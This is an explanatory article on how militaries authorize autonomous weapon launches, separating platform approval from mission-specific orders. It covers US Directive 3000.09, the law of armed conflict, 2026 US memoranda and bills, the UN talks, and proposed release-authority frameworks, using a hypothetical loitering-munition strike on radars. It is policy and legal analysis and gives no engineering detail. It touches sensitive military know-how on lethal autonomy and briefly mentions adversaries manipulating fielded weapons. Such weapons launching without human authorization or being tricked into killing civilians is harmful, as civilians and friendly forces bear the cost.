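# Authorizing autonomous weapon launches by mission, target, place and time

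## Approving a weapon and authorizing its use

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one in the main US policy document on the subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued by the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). States have not agreed on a definition for use in international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains that the weapon triggers a strike based on sensor information and a generalized "target profile", a description such as a shape or a radar signal. The person who activates the weapon therefore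 does not choose the particular target or know exactly when or where the strike will fall.

Such weapons have existed for decades. The ICRC points out that some warships carry defences that detect and engage incoming missiles on their own. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, could find and destroy enemy radars without an operator. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a commentary on the US policy, gives a more recent example, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. The V2U can reportedly pick out and attack targets where its operators have no radio contact with it.

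A military makes two separate decisions about an autonomous weapon. Platform approval allows a force to buy, field, connect or keep ready a type of weapon, or one item of it. Launch authorization is permission from a responsible commander to use a weapon for one mission, within stated limits of target, place and time. People rarely confuse the two with older weapons. A howitzer that has passed every acceptance test still doesn't fire until somebody sends its crew a fire mission. The two are easier to confuse with an autonomous weapon because software now does much of what a crew used to do by hand. Software can check in a fraction of a second whether a weapon is genuine, connected, loaded and working, but it is harder to establish whether anyone has ordered an attack.

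### Fielding, activation, launch and engagement

The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, or placing it into such use, as opposed to testing it or taking it on exercises. A fielded weapon may go decades without attacking anything. Activation means switching on the functions that let the weapon select and attack targets. The department's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on this word, but its glossary does not define it. Launch is the moment when the weapon leaves its tube, rail or aircraft. Engagement is an attack on one target.

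The target can be found at different points in this sequence. On a warship, the crew activates the anti-missile system and its radar scans the sky. The system launches an interceptor only after a missile appears, and the engagement follows within seconds. A pilot also usually finds a tank before firing a guided missile at it. With a loitering munition, the crew launches it towards an area where they expect targets to be, and the munition finds one later or finds none.

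In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander wants to destroy mobile air-defence radars, vehicles that help an enemy track and shoot down aircraft. The brigade's staff believes some of them are hiding in a 10 km by 10 km square of countryside. The plan is to send one loitering munition against them between 14:00 and 14:40. The square is the engagement area, within which the weapon may attack. The forty minutes are the time window, during which the authorization is valid.

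Suppose the crew launches a munition at 14:00 and its sensor picks up a matching signal at 14:30. A pilot over the same area could keep making decisions during that half hour. The pilot might see that the radar had been parked next to a clinic, or hear on the radio that friendly scouts had just entered the area. If the signal looked odd, the pilot could fly round again or ask headquarters. Nobody can do this when the munition operates autonomously and out of contact, so the commander has to settle these matters before 14:00, in general terms and without having seen the radar. The order has to specify what counts as a target, where the munition may attack and until when. Someone must also have decided what the munition will do if the situation is unclear.

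Even a careful decision to attack can be outdated by the time the weapon arrives. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance had detected 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have broken formation to seek cover. Because the brigade approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, it is uncertain whether the drones may now search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, even inside the area the brigade had assigned to them.

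The radar mission has a version of this problem from the outset. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels qualifies as a specific target group, but a general class of targets, or a model of tank, does not. "Mobile air-defence radars in this box" looks very much like a class of targets limited to one area, so in this use the munition is an autonomous weapon, and no operator will select the individual radar.

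The ICRC (2026) holds that the people who plan, decide on or execute an attack must judge its lawfulness themselves and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine process. It doubts that users can do this well when they do not know the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. US policy is more permissive. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment over the use of force requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. For a munition that may lose contact after launch, both positions make the launch order especially important, because it is the last point at which the commander can count on being able to exercise judgment.

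### What platform approval establishes

Several offices must agree before an autonomous munition reaches the brigade, and each examines something different. The purchasing office confirms that the weapon meets a stated need and that the force can afford it. In the United States, senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for certain defensive and non-lethal systems.

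Safety certification deals mainly with accidents. Engineers assess whether the munition could explode in storage, injure its own crew or catch fire in a truck. Their findings apply to a specific configuration and way of using it, so a new battery or warhead may require another assessment. A munition that is safe to handle can still attack the wrong vehicle.

In a legal review, a state examines a weapon before fielding it to determine whether its forces can use it lawfully. The lawyers consider the weapon's design and intended uses, and in the United States they must address domestic law as well as the law of war. They cannot examine an attack that nobody has planned yet. A reviewer who approves a munition for use against radars has not judged whether striking a particular radar beside a clinic at 14:30 on a given day would cause excessive harm to civilians.

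Network approval, called an "authority to operate", is a cybersecurity decision in which an official accepts the risk of letting a system run on military networks and exchange data with them. Despite its name, it gives no authority to fire. A related approval, spectrum certification, covers the radio frequencies the equipment uses, so that it and other users don't interfere with each other.

All these approvals apply to a type of weapon or to a single item of that type, and they usually hold for any number of missions. The officials who sign them do not know what will be in the target area during a particular mission. The approvals still constrain the commander, who must not use the munition in ways that its testing and certification did not cover. But the Department of Defense separately requires people who authorize the use of such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance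 with the law of war, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement (orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use weapons). This separate duty would be unnecessary if fielding approval had already settled those matters for every future attack.

A weapon's technical capacity does not determine how much autonomy its users will allow it. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission cycle by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack each potential target.

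### Identity, connection, data and readiness

At 13:55 the brigade's munition is in its launch tube, and a computer in the launcher has to allow or block the launch. The computer can easily verify four facts about the munition, and a hurried designer might mistake any one of them, or all four together, for permission to launch.

A cryptographic certificate, a digital credential that is very hard to forge, can prove that a munition is the item with a certain serial number from a certain factory. With a further check on the munition's software, the launcher can also confirm that it runs a version that passed review. These checks guard against counterfeits and tampering, but they don't show whether anyone has authorized a launch. The certificate is valid during both battle and routine maintenance, and it remains valid after an enemy captures the launcher unless someone cancels it.

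Computer security specialists distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which establishes what that person or machine may do. A hotel guest's passport proves who she is, but her booking determines which room she may enter. Similarly, if a message carries the brigade commander's digital signature, and the commander has kept the signing key safe, then the message came from the commander, but it might only be a request for a battery report. If it is an order to attack, the commander also needs release authority, which is the power of a given level of command to order the use of a given weapon. A brigade commander might not have that authority for this munition.

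A munition's access to the network proves that an official approved the connection at some point, that the munition's credentials are still valid and that the link is working now. It does not prove that anyone has authorized a launch. Munitions connect for many reasons, most of them routine, such as when a technician downloads fault logs, the battalion sends out new maps or a crew rehearses a launch it does not intend to carry out. Nor does a lost link prove that a launch was unauthorized, because a munition that left with a valid order may lose its link on the way.

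Targeting data is the easiest of the four to mistake for an order. If the munition's memory holds the radar's profile and the corners of the box, it holds a target and a place, which are much of what a commander would have to specify. But the data's presence proves only that a person or program loaded it. Staffs prepare options that commanders reject. Crews load data early to save time, and data from the previous day may still be in memory.

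Software now writes some of these plans. Just Security cites "agentic warfare", an idea from the company Scale AI in which AI agents would gather incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. Such a proposal could reach a launcher in the same format as a plan that a commander had approved, unless someone designs the format to show the difference. The US government has acknowledged the concern. In a June 2026 memorandum, reported in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

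Finally, technical readiness means that the munition has passed its self-test: the battery has charge, the sensor responds, the navigation system has a position and the box is within range. The munition would therefore probably work. But waiting units are normally ready, and armies spend a great deal of money keeping weapons ready for years without using them.

At 13:55, all four checks pass. The certificate is valid, and the self-test shows no faults. The munition has been on the network since the battalion sent out its maps that morning, and the radar profile and the box are in memory because a staff officer prepared the mission overnight. But the commander has not decided whether to attack, perhaps because a neighbouring unit wants to move through the box at 14:15 and the commander is waiting to hear. Every check would give the same result if the order had gone out, so adding more checks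 of the same sort would not help. If the launcher's software treats four passes as permission, it will launch the munition on an attack that nobody ordered.

A person pressing the launch button sometimes supplies the missing decision. If the commander is standing beside the crew, the order and the launch are a few seconds apart and there is little room for error. In other cases, the person at the button is an authenticated operator who sees a complete plan and four green lights and reasonably assumes that someone higher up has approved it. When a force launches from unattended containers, there may be no one at the button. The launcher therefore needs a further item that only the commander's decision can produce and that specifies the mission and its limits. It also needs an interlock, separate from the targeting software, that blocks release when that item is missing.

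### The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026

Under a recent US policy, approval of a platform and permission to use it move at different speeds. On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a five-page memorandum to get counter-drone equipment to troops faster. The department made it public on 2 October. This equipment detects or stops drones and ranges from passive sensors to weapons. Much of it is not autonomous in the sense above, and the policy is mainly about defending sites inside the United States, so it is relevant to approvals in general but only indirectly to loitering munitions.

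Hegseth's targets were all forms of platform approval. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) lists four of them:

- Authority to operate: a single department-wide process, due within 30 days, is to cut the approval of tested systems from months to days or weeks.
- Spectrum: the chief information officer is to review how units request radio frequencies and recommend ways to speed up approval.
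- Weapons safety: once a system has passed review in a given configuration and for a given use, the services may not review it again unless a material change has introduced some new risk.
- Legal review: lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and components of the department must share completed reviews.

The memorandum also requires officials to speed their decisions by using existing paperwork when another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, a configuration or a test result, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. When testing points to low or manageable risk, they are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Refusing now takes more work, because every denial needs a written rationale and goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.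 In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesman for the task force describes the policy as "treating administrative delay as risk".

It makes sense for the services to share approvals of this kind. If the Army has established that a jammer does not overheat, the Air Force learns little by repeating the test. A decision to use the jammer against a particular drone over a particular base does not transfer in the same way, and the department did not try to make such decisions transferable. According to its release, the memorandum leaves existing policies and procedures on operational use unchanged, including those for activities under section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the protection of certain military facilities and assets from drones. Hegseth's principles also include this distinction. In ExecutiveGov's summary,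 buying or delivering a system counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires, among other things, that they have the necessary permissions.

The memorandum's title, "Accelerating Employment of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems to Protect American Airspace Sovereignty", could have been clearer. In military English, "employment" normally means use in operations, so a reader who saw only the title might well conclude that Hegseth had loosened the rules on shooting down drones.

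A corrected copy dated 5 November followed. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes only changes to who handles the legal work. The new text drops references to a deputy general counsel for certain unmanned-systems programs, including a line that gave that lawyer a part in coordinating fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. None of the reported corrections changes the rules on use, and Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain them.

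Those rules are in other documents and don't follow from a jammer's safety certificate. In January 2026 the task force released separate guidance for domestic bases, which it announced in the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*. The guidance lets the civilian heads of the services designate which facilities the protection covers and delegate that power, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Task Force Issues New Counter-Drone Playbook*. A base commander judges whether a drone is a threat from the "totality of circumstances", and must issue operating procedures for the base within 60 days.

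Permission to use a weapon can also lag behind the equipment for administrative reasons. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that, as of May 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the military services kept separate lists of the facilities and assets covered under section 130i, and that the lists disagreed. A base could then have had a tested and certified jammer switched on while appearing on only one of the lists, leaving it unclear whether its commander had the statute's protection.

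## What law and policy require of each use

The brigade's strike on enemy radars would be an attack in war, unlike the defence of a domestic base, so the law of armed conflict, the international rules for how parties may fight, would apply. An American brigade would also have to follow the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

### The law of armed conflict

The standard wording of the main rules is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding custom.

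The principle of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An enemy air-defence radar almost always meets this test, but whether a lorry does can depend on whether it is carrying shells or flour at the time.

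The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule sets no fixed ratio between the two. A commander might reasonably accept some risk to a farmhouse to destroy the only radar covering a valley that friendly aircraft must fly through tomorrow. If headquarters then cancels the flight, destroying the radar brings less advantage, and the same risk to the farmhouse may be excessive.

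The rule of precautions applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons, methods and timing that keep civilian harm down. When circumstances permit, they must warn civilians whom the attack may affect. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

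These rules apply to each attack because they depend on facts that nobody can know when buying a weapon, such as who is in the farmhouse and what the radar is protecting. Other rules apply to types of weapon. Treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers outright, and a weapon that no user can direct at a specific military objective is unlawful everywhere. A legal review checks whether a weapon breaks rules of this second kind.

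The duty to cancel is the hardest to meet with a munition that is out of contact. A lawyer could treat the launch as the attack, or treat each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the munition finds a radar. The practical result is much the same, because either way the last human judgment comes before 14:00. The commander needs good grounds to believe that an attack would be lawful wherever in those 100 square kilometres a radar turns up before 14:40, but does not need to know where the radars are. If one corner of the box contains a town, the commander may lack those grounds and can exclude that corner.

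### Human judgment, time and area in Directive 3000.09

The directive is internal policy and binds the whole department. It covers both the design and the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not mines or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Its best-known clause requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this wording when it replaced the original 2012 directive, as Paul Scharre (2023) notes in *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary for the think tank CNAS. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, adds that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it has been central to the American position in UN talks.

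The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. This is a fair reason not to write a single rule, since a ship's anti-missile system and a loitering munition call for different arrangements. But the phrase does little to help a brigade commander decide how much to find out about a box before sending a munition into it.

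Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack. The directive does not require this, and it sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. If the official meant only that a person always decides to launch, the statement is closer to the policy.

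The department's doctrine also considers systems that would go beyond that arrangement. In April 2026, the department revised its manual on joint targeting, which covers how the armed forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The manual also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

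The clause most relevant to a single mission requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints. If the weapon cannot do so, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. A munition that has lost its link to the operator cannot obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

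The 2012 version limited only time. Scharre identifies the area limit as new and concludes that the department can no longer field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. But the passage also became softer, since the earlier text required measures that would "ensure" this performance.

The directive sets no maximum duration or area. Limits of a week and a whole province would satisfy its wording if the commander intended them, although it is hard to see how the commander could make the judgments the law requires over such an area and period. The commander therefore has to set both limits for each mission. The directive does not specify how the commander should record them or pass them to the weapon.

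Its glossary also uses those intentions to define an "unintended engagement", which is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If the brigade's munition destroys a radar of the right model 300 metres outside the box, whether this was an unintended engagement depends on what the commander meant by the box. Without a clear order, investigators would have to reconstruct that from people's memories.

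The weapon's controls must also show operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon did not need senior review, the heads of the combatant commands, who direct US forces in the field, may not modify it to work in a way that would have needed review.

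### The senior review and its waiver

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, for which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

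Before development, the officials verify that the design will allow appropriate human judgment and that the system can keep its engagements within the intended time and area, or stop or ask for human input if it cannot. They also examine how the design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the controls, training and doctrine work in practice, and for a completed legal review. The pre-fielding requirements do not repeat the check on time and area, though the general policy still applies.

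The exemptions are mostly defensive. Supervised systems are exempt from the review if they protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and if they engage only equipment. The 2023 text widened this group. Scharre explains that under the old version, people were expected to be at the same location as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand, while the new one allows networked defence from elsewhere and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The brigade's munition is an offensive weapon that selects its own radar targets, so it would need the full review. According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorize the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. No reports contradict this, but the Pentagon has not directly confirmed it.

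The department must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. A munition approved for use against radars in open country might therefore need a new review before anyone used it against lorries in a city. This rule restricts use, but only by category, so one approval could cover hundreds of different missions.

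In cases of urgent military need, any reviewing official may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver covers only the review requirements, so the policy on human judgment, the limits of time and area, and the duty of care on people who authorize an attack all stay in force. But senior officials use the review to verify that a weapon can observe such limits, so after a waiver the commander has less reason to trust that it will.

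Section 1061 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, added to the US Code a duty to notify Congress of these waivers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the department must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. A force could fire the weapon many times in those 30 days. An amendment that a member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed in June would have required the notice to include any safeguards and the mission or operational context in which the department expects to use the weapon. The notice would then have more closely reflected how the weapon would be used, but it still would not have covered individual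 launches.

Critics say the directive's main weakness is that the executive branch can change it alone. One told Small Wars Journal that the executive can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise such directives without congressional approval. Another, Tsotniashvili, said that ambiguity serves the people who deploy the systems. "Quietly" is a little strong now. Basumallik and colleagues note that the fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, and that the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Unless it passes a law, Congress can still only object to a change after it is made.

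Defenders see the directive as a set of conditions under which useful weapons can be approved. When the 2023 version came out, Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it prohibits no particular weapon and was "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. He said one aim was to make the language clear to people inside and outside the Pentagon. The later confusion over the phrase about human judgment suggests that the department did not make at least that part clear.

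Written policy also has to reach the people who build weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It covered six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memorandum that is separate from Directive 3000.09. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The answers on monitoring are worrying because the directive requires a monitoring regime before weapons subject to senior review can be fielded, although the sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage or were not weapons.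 The office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the Pentagon to respect the chain of command when it adopts AI. Section 3 gives the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Officials may have missed the deadline, or may have issued an update without releasing it.

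The memorandum could lead drafters to make the new text either looser or stricter. It tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a drafter could count a second senior review among them. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Because nobody can monitor a munition that has lost its link, a drafter who took the definition literally would have to restrict such weapons more than the 2023 directive does, or explain how limits set before launch can substitute for monitoring and correction.

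Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He described the existing directive as a set of rigorous procedures to ensure that weapons have geographic limits, allow termination and resist manipulation. His six questions concerned:

- measures against friendly fire, including from targets that AI systems recommend;
- whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to bases in allied countries;
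- the balance between fast adoption and protection against enemy manipulation;
- safeguards for civilians in host countries;
- whether the department briefs allies about autonomous weapons in their territory;
- staff and resources for reducing civilian harm.

Gallego requested answers by 26 June. He wrote before anyone outside the Pentagon could have read a new draft, so his letter is evidence of his concerns, not of any change in the rules. His point about allies is that if an enemy can trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in a host country, the host may restrict or end American use of its bases, which would help the enemy more than destroying the weapon would.

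### The Senate's draft and the Anthropic dispute

A statute would be harder to rewrite than a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a section on autonomous weapons in its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The section largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It also includes much of Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons, *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

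The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it requires. Systems would have to let human operators supervise them and give those operators a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control and adequate monitoring data. They would also have to record target selection data and logic. The draft would write the senior review into law, set up a repository for failures and near misses, and ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang reports that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

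The legality of the radar mission would depend largely on how lawyers read "allow for supervision". The brigade's munition could comply if operators only need to be able to supervise it whenever they have a link. If supervision has to last until impact, no one could lawfully send the munition into an area where it was likely to lose contact.

The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would tell the department to revise the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the revision would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change". The extension would fill a gap in the current policy, which covers weapons but not the software that draws up a list of targets before a commander sees it.

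Neither text is law. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes where the bills stood in mid-November. The House had passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate's version had stalled on 14 July, when a motion to end debate on taking it up failed, and committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. They were still negotiating on 28 November, according to Huber's column *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. The autonomous-weapons text might well survive that, because Democrats will control the new Senate and Reed, one of the text's originators, is in line to chair the committee.

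The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on.

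A supplier's ban on a whole kind of use would block careful missions along with reckless ones, and a supplier that could stop a launch would hold a veto outside the chain of command. There is a case for denying companies that veto, but then all the limits have to come from the law, the department's policy and the commander's order.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts does the detailed work and decides by consensus, so a single state can block an outcome. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding instrument by 2026. States have not met that goal, and one reason, according to Just Security, is that they have not agreed on a definition.

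The group's 2023 report nevertheless bears closely on launch authorization. It says states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. It also calls for training and instructions for operators. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 has equivalent provisions for duration and area but none for scale, meaning roughly how many attacks a weapon or group of weapons may carry out. Scale would matter a great deal if the brigade sent fifty munitions, though it hardly matters for a single munition that can dive only once.

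The experts then worked on elements for a possible instrument, under a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be binding. They agreed on elements in September 2026. In November, the convention's review conference extended the talks by two years, so states still have no treaty to apply.

The ICRC has called for binding rules since 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale much like those in the 2023 report. It would also restrict their use to situations without civilians present and require human supervisors who can intervene in time. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, also wants a treaty that prohibits weapons that target people and requires meaningful human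 control over the others. Russia, India, Israel and the United States have opposed new binding rules, broadly because they consider existing law adequate or a treaty premature.

The two camps agree more on how to limit a mission than on whether a treaty should require those limits. The radar mission has the limits on target, time and area that the ICRC proposes, but it would have trouble meeting the ICRC's proposed requirements on supervision if the munition lost its link, and on civilians if the farmhouse was occupied. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit a version of the munition that searched for armed men. Under the American directive, that version would need senior approval, and each attack would still have to comply with the law of armed conflict.

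## Who may authorize a launch and what the order must contain

The law assigns the last judgment before a launch to the commander, but an army has commanders at several levels. A division, brigade or battalion commander might want to send a munition against an enemy radar. Release authority determines which of them may do so.

In the American system, the President and the Secretary of War give strategic direction, which senior commanders turn into objectives and rules of engagement. Cherry and Johnson, two officers teaching law at the US Naval War College, explain in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that these rules can restrict an autonomous weapon's targets, geographic range, time on station and use of munitions. Within the rules, staffs nominate targets, compare the weapons that could hit them and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander then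 approves, rejects or changes the plan.

When a target turns up unexpectedly, units use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The commander approves the attack in the fourth step, after somebody has found and tracked the target. In the radar mission, however, the commander approves the attack before the munition finds the radar.

### Passing authority down

Suppose the theatre commander allows this type of munition to attack air-defence radars and rocket launchers, for at most two hours per launch. The division commander lets the brigade commander authorize launches, but only against radars, within the brigade's own sector and for at most one hour. The brigade commander can then order a forty-minute search of a box in that sector. A ninety-minute search would need the division commander's approval, and a three-hour search would need the theatre commander's.

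At each step, a delegate may pass on the same authority or less, but never more. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, cites the rule that a delegate cannot delegate further without authority. Its design limits the authority in each delegation, and software can enforce the limits by checking signed delegations against one another. These limits also have a practical purpose. The theatre commander may have set a two-hour limit because friendly aircraft will cross the sector later, and a brigade that had not been told this could endanger them by extending it.

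A delegation should also state whether the brigade commander may pass release authority to a battalion, and who holds it when the commander is asleep, out of contact or dead. Deputies and duty officers often issue orders in a commander's name. If the delegation does not mention them, the munition may sit unused when the brigade needs it, or someone may use the commander's credentials, which is worse because the record will then show a decision the commander never made.

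### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, argues that American policy gives a good deal of guidance on developing autonomous weapons but hardly any on using them. The US Army War College published his monograph in January, though it is not official policy. He notes that "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in Directive 3000.09, and that the instruction to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war could apply to any weapon.

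Deveraux is mostly right. The directive limits engagements in time and area and tells the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to develop employment concepts and doctrine, but it mostly leaves the rules of use for others to write. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far they have got. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Cherry and Johnson see less of a problem, concluding that existing law, rules of engagement and the targeting process already provide enough command and control. But the process they describe covers how to decide on a strike and does not settle which commander may release a particular autonomous weapon. Deveraux's complaint is strongest on that point. The update that President Trump ordered in June would be a natural place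 to settle who has that authority.

Deveraux's framework has four parts, which he calls certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Certification means training people specifically on autonomous weapons. One organization, such as the Army's Fires Center of Excellence, would be responsible for the doctrine and training, and operators would formally qualify through coursework and graded simulated missions. Authority covers who may release which weapon. Accountability covers reporting and investigating attacks that go wrong, possibly with a mishap database like the one for military aviation.

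The restrictions come in two layers. The department could forbid some uses outright, such as attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that are easily confused with civilian ones. Deveraux prefers a few explicit bans to a short list of permitted targets, because allowing only targets like air-defence systems and tracked vehicles would make the weapons much less useful. The rest he leaves to the staff planning each mission, who would work through a checklist:

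- the flight paths, the engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact;
- narrower target restrictions for the particular weapon and phase of the operation, modelled on the attack-guidance matrix that staffs already use to coordinate fire support;
- the tactical reasons for using an autonomous weapon, such as degraded communications, a lack of air support or a unit in extreme danger.

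He tries the framework on three future missions: hunting critical targets, protecting troops with a "bubble" of small drones, and denying ground to an enemy with an airborne minefield. He considers suppressing air defences the most straightforward hunt, which fits the brigade's case. The minefield is more troubling. In one version, the munitions may attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. In another, they watch an enemy supply route and may attack when they detect three or more vehicles or a bulk fuel system, but three lorries on that road could be carrying families rather than ammunition. A certified staff could complete the checklist for either version, so the mission's safety would depend on what they wrote in it.

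### How high to hold release authority

Deveraux would vary release authority by theatre and type of weapon. He models this on release authority for the Army Tactical Missile System, a long-range missile, and the Family of Scatterable Mines, which forces can spread over an area from a distance. The most controversial autonomous weapons, which would operate deep in enemy territory, might need approval from a division or a joint task force. Brigades or even battalions could approve the release of less controversial ones. He warns that reserving release for the Secretary of War or a combatant commander would turn "a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" that forces would seldom use.

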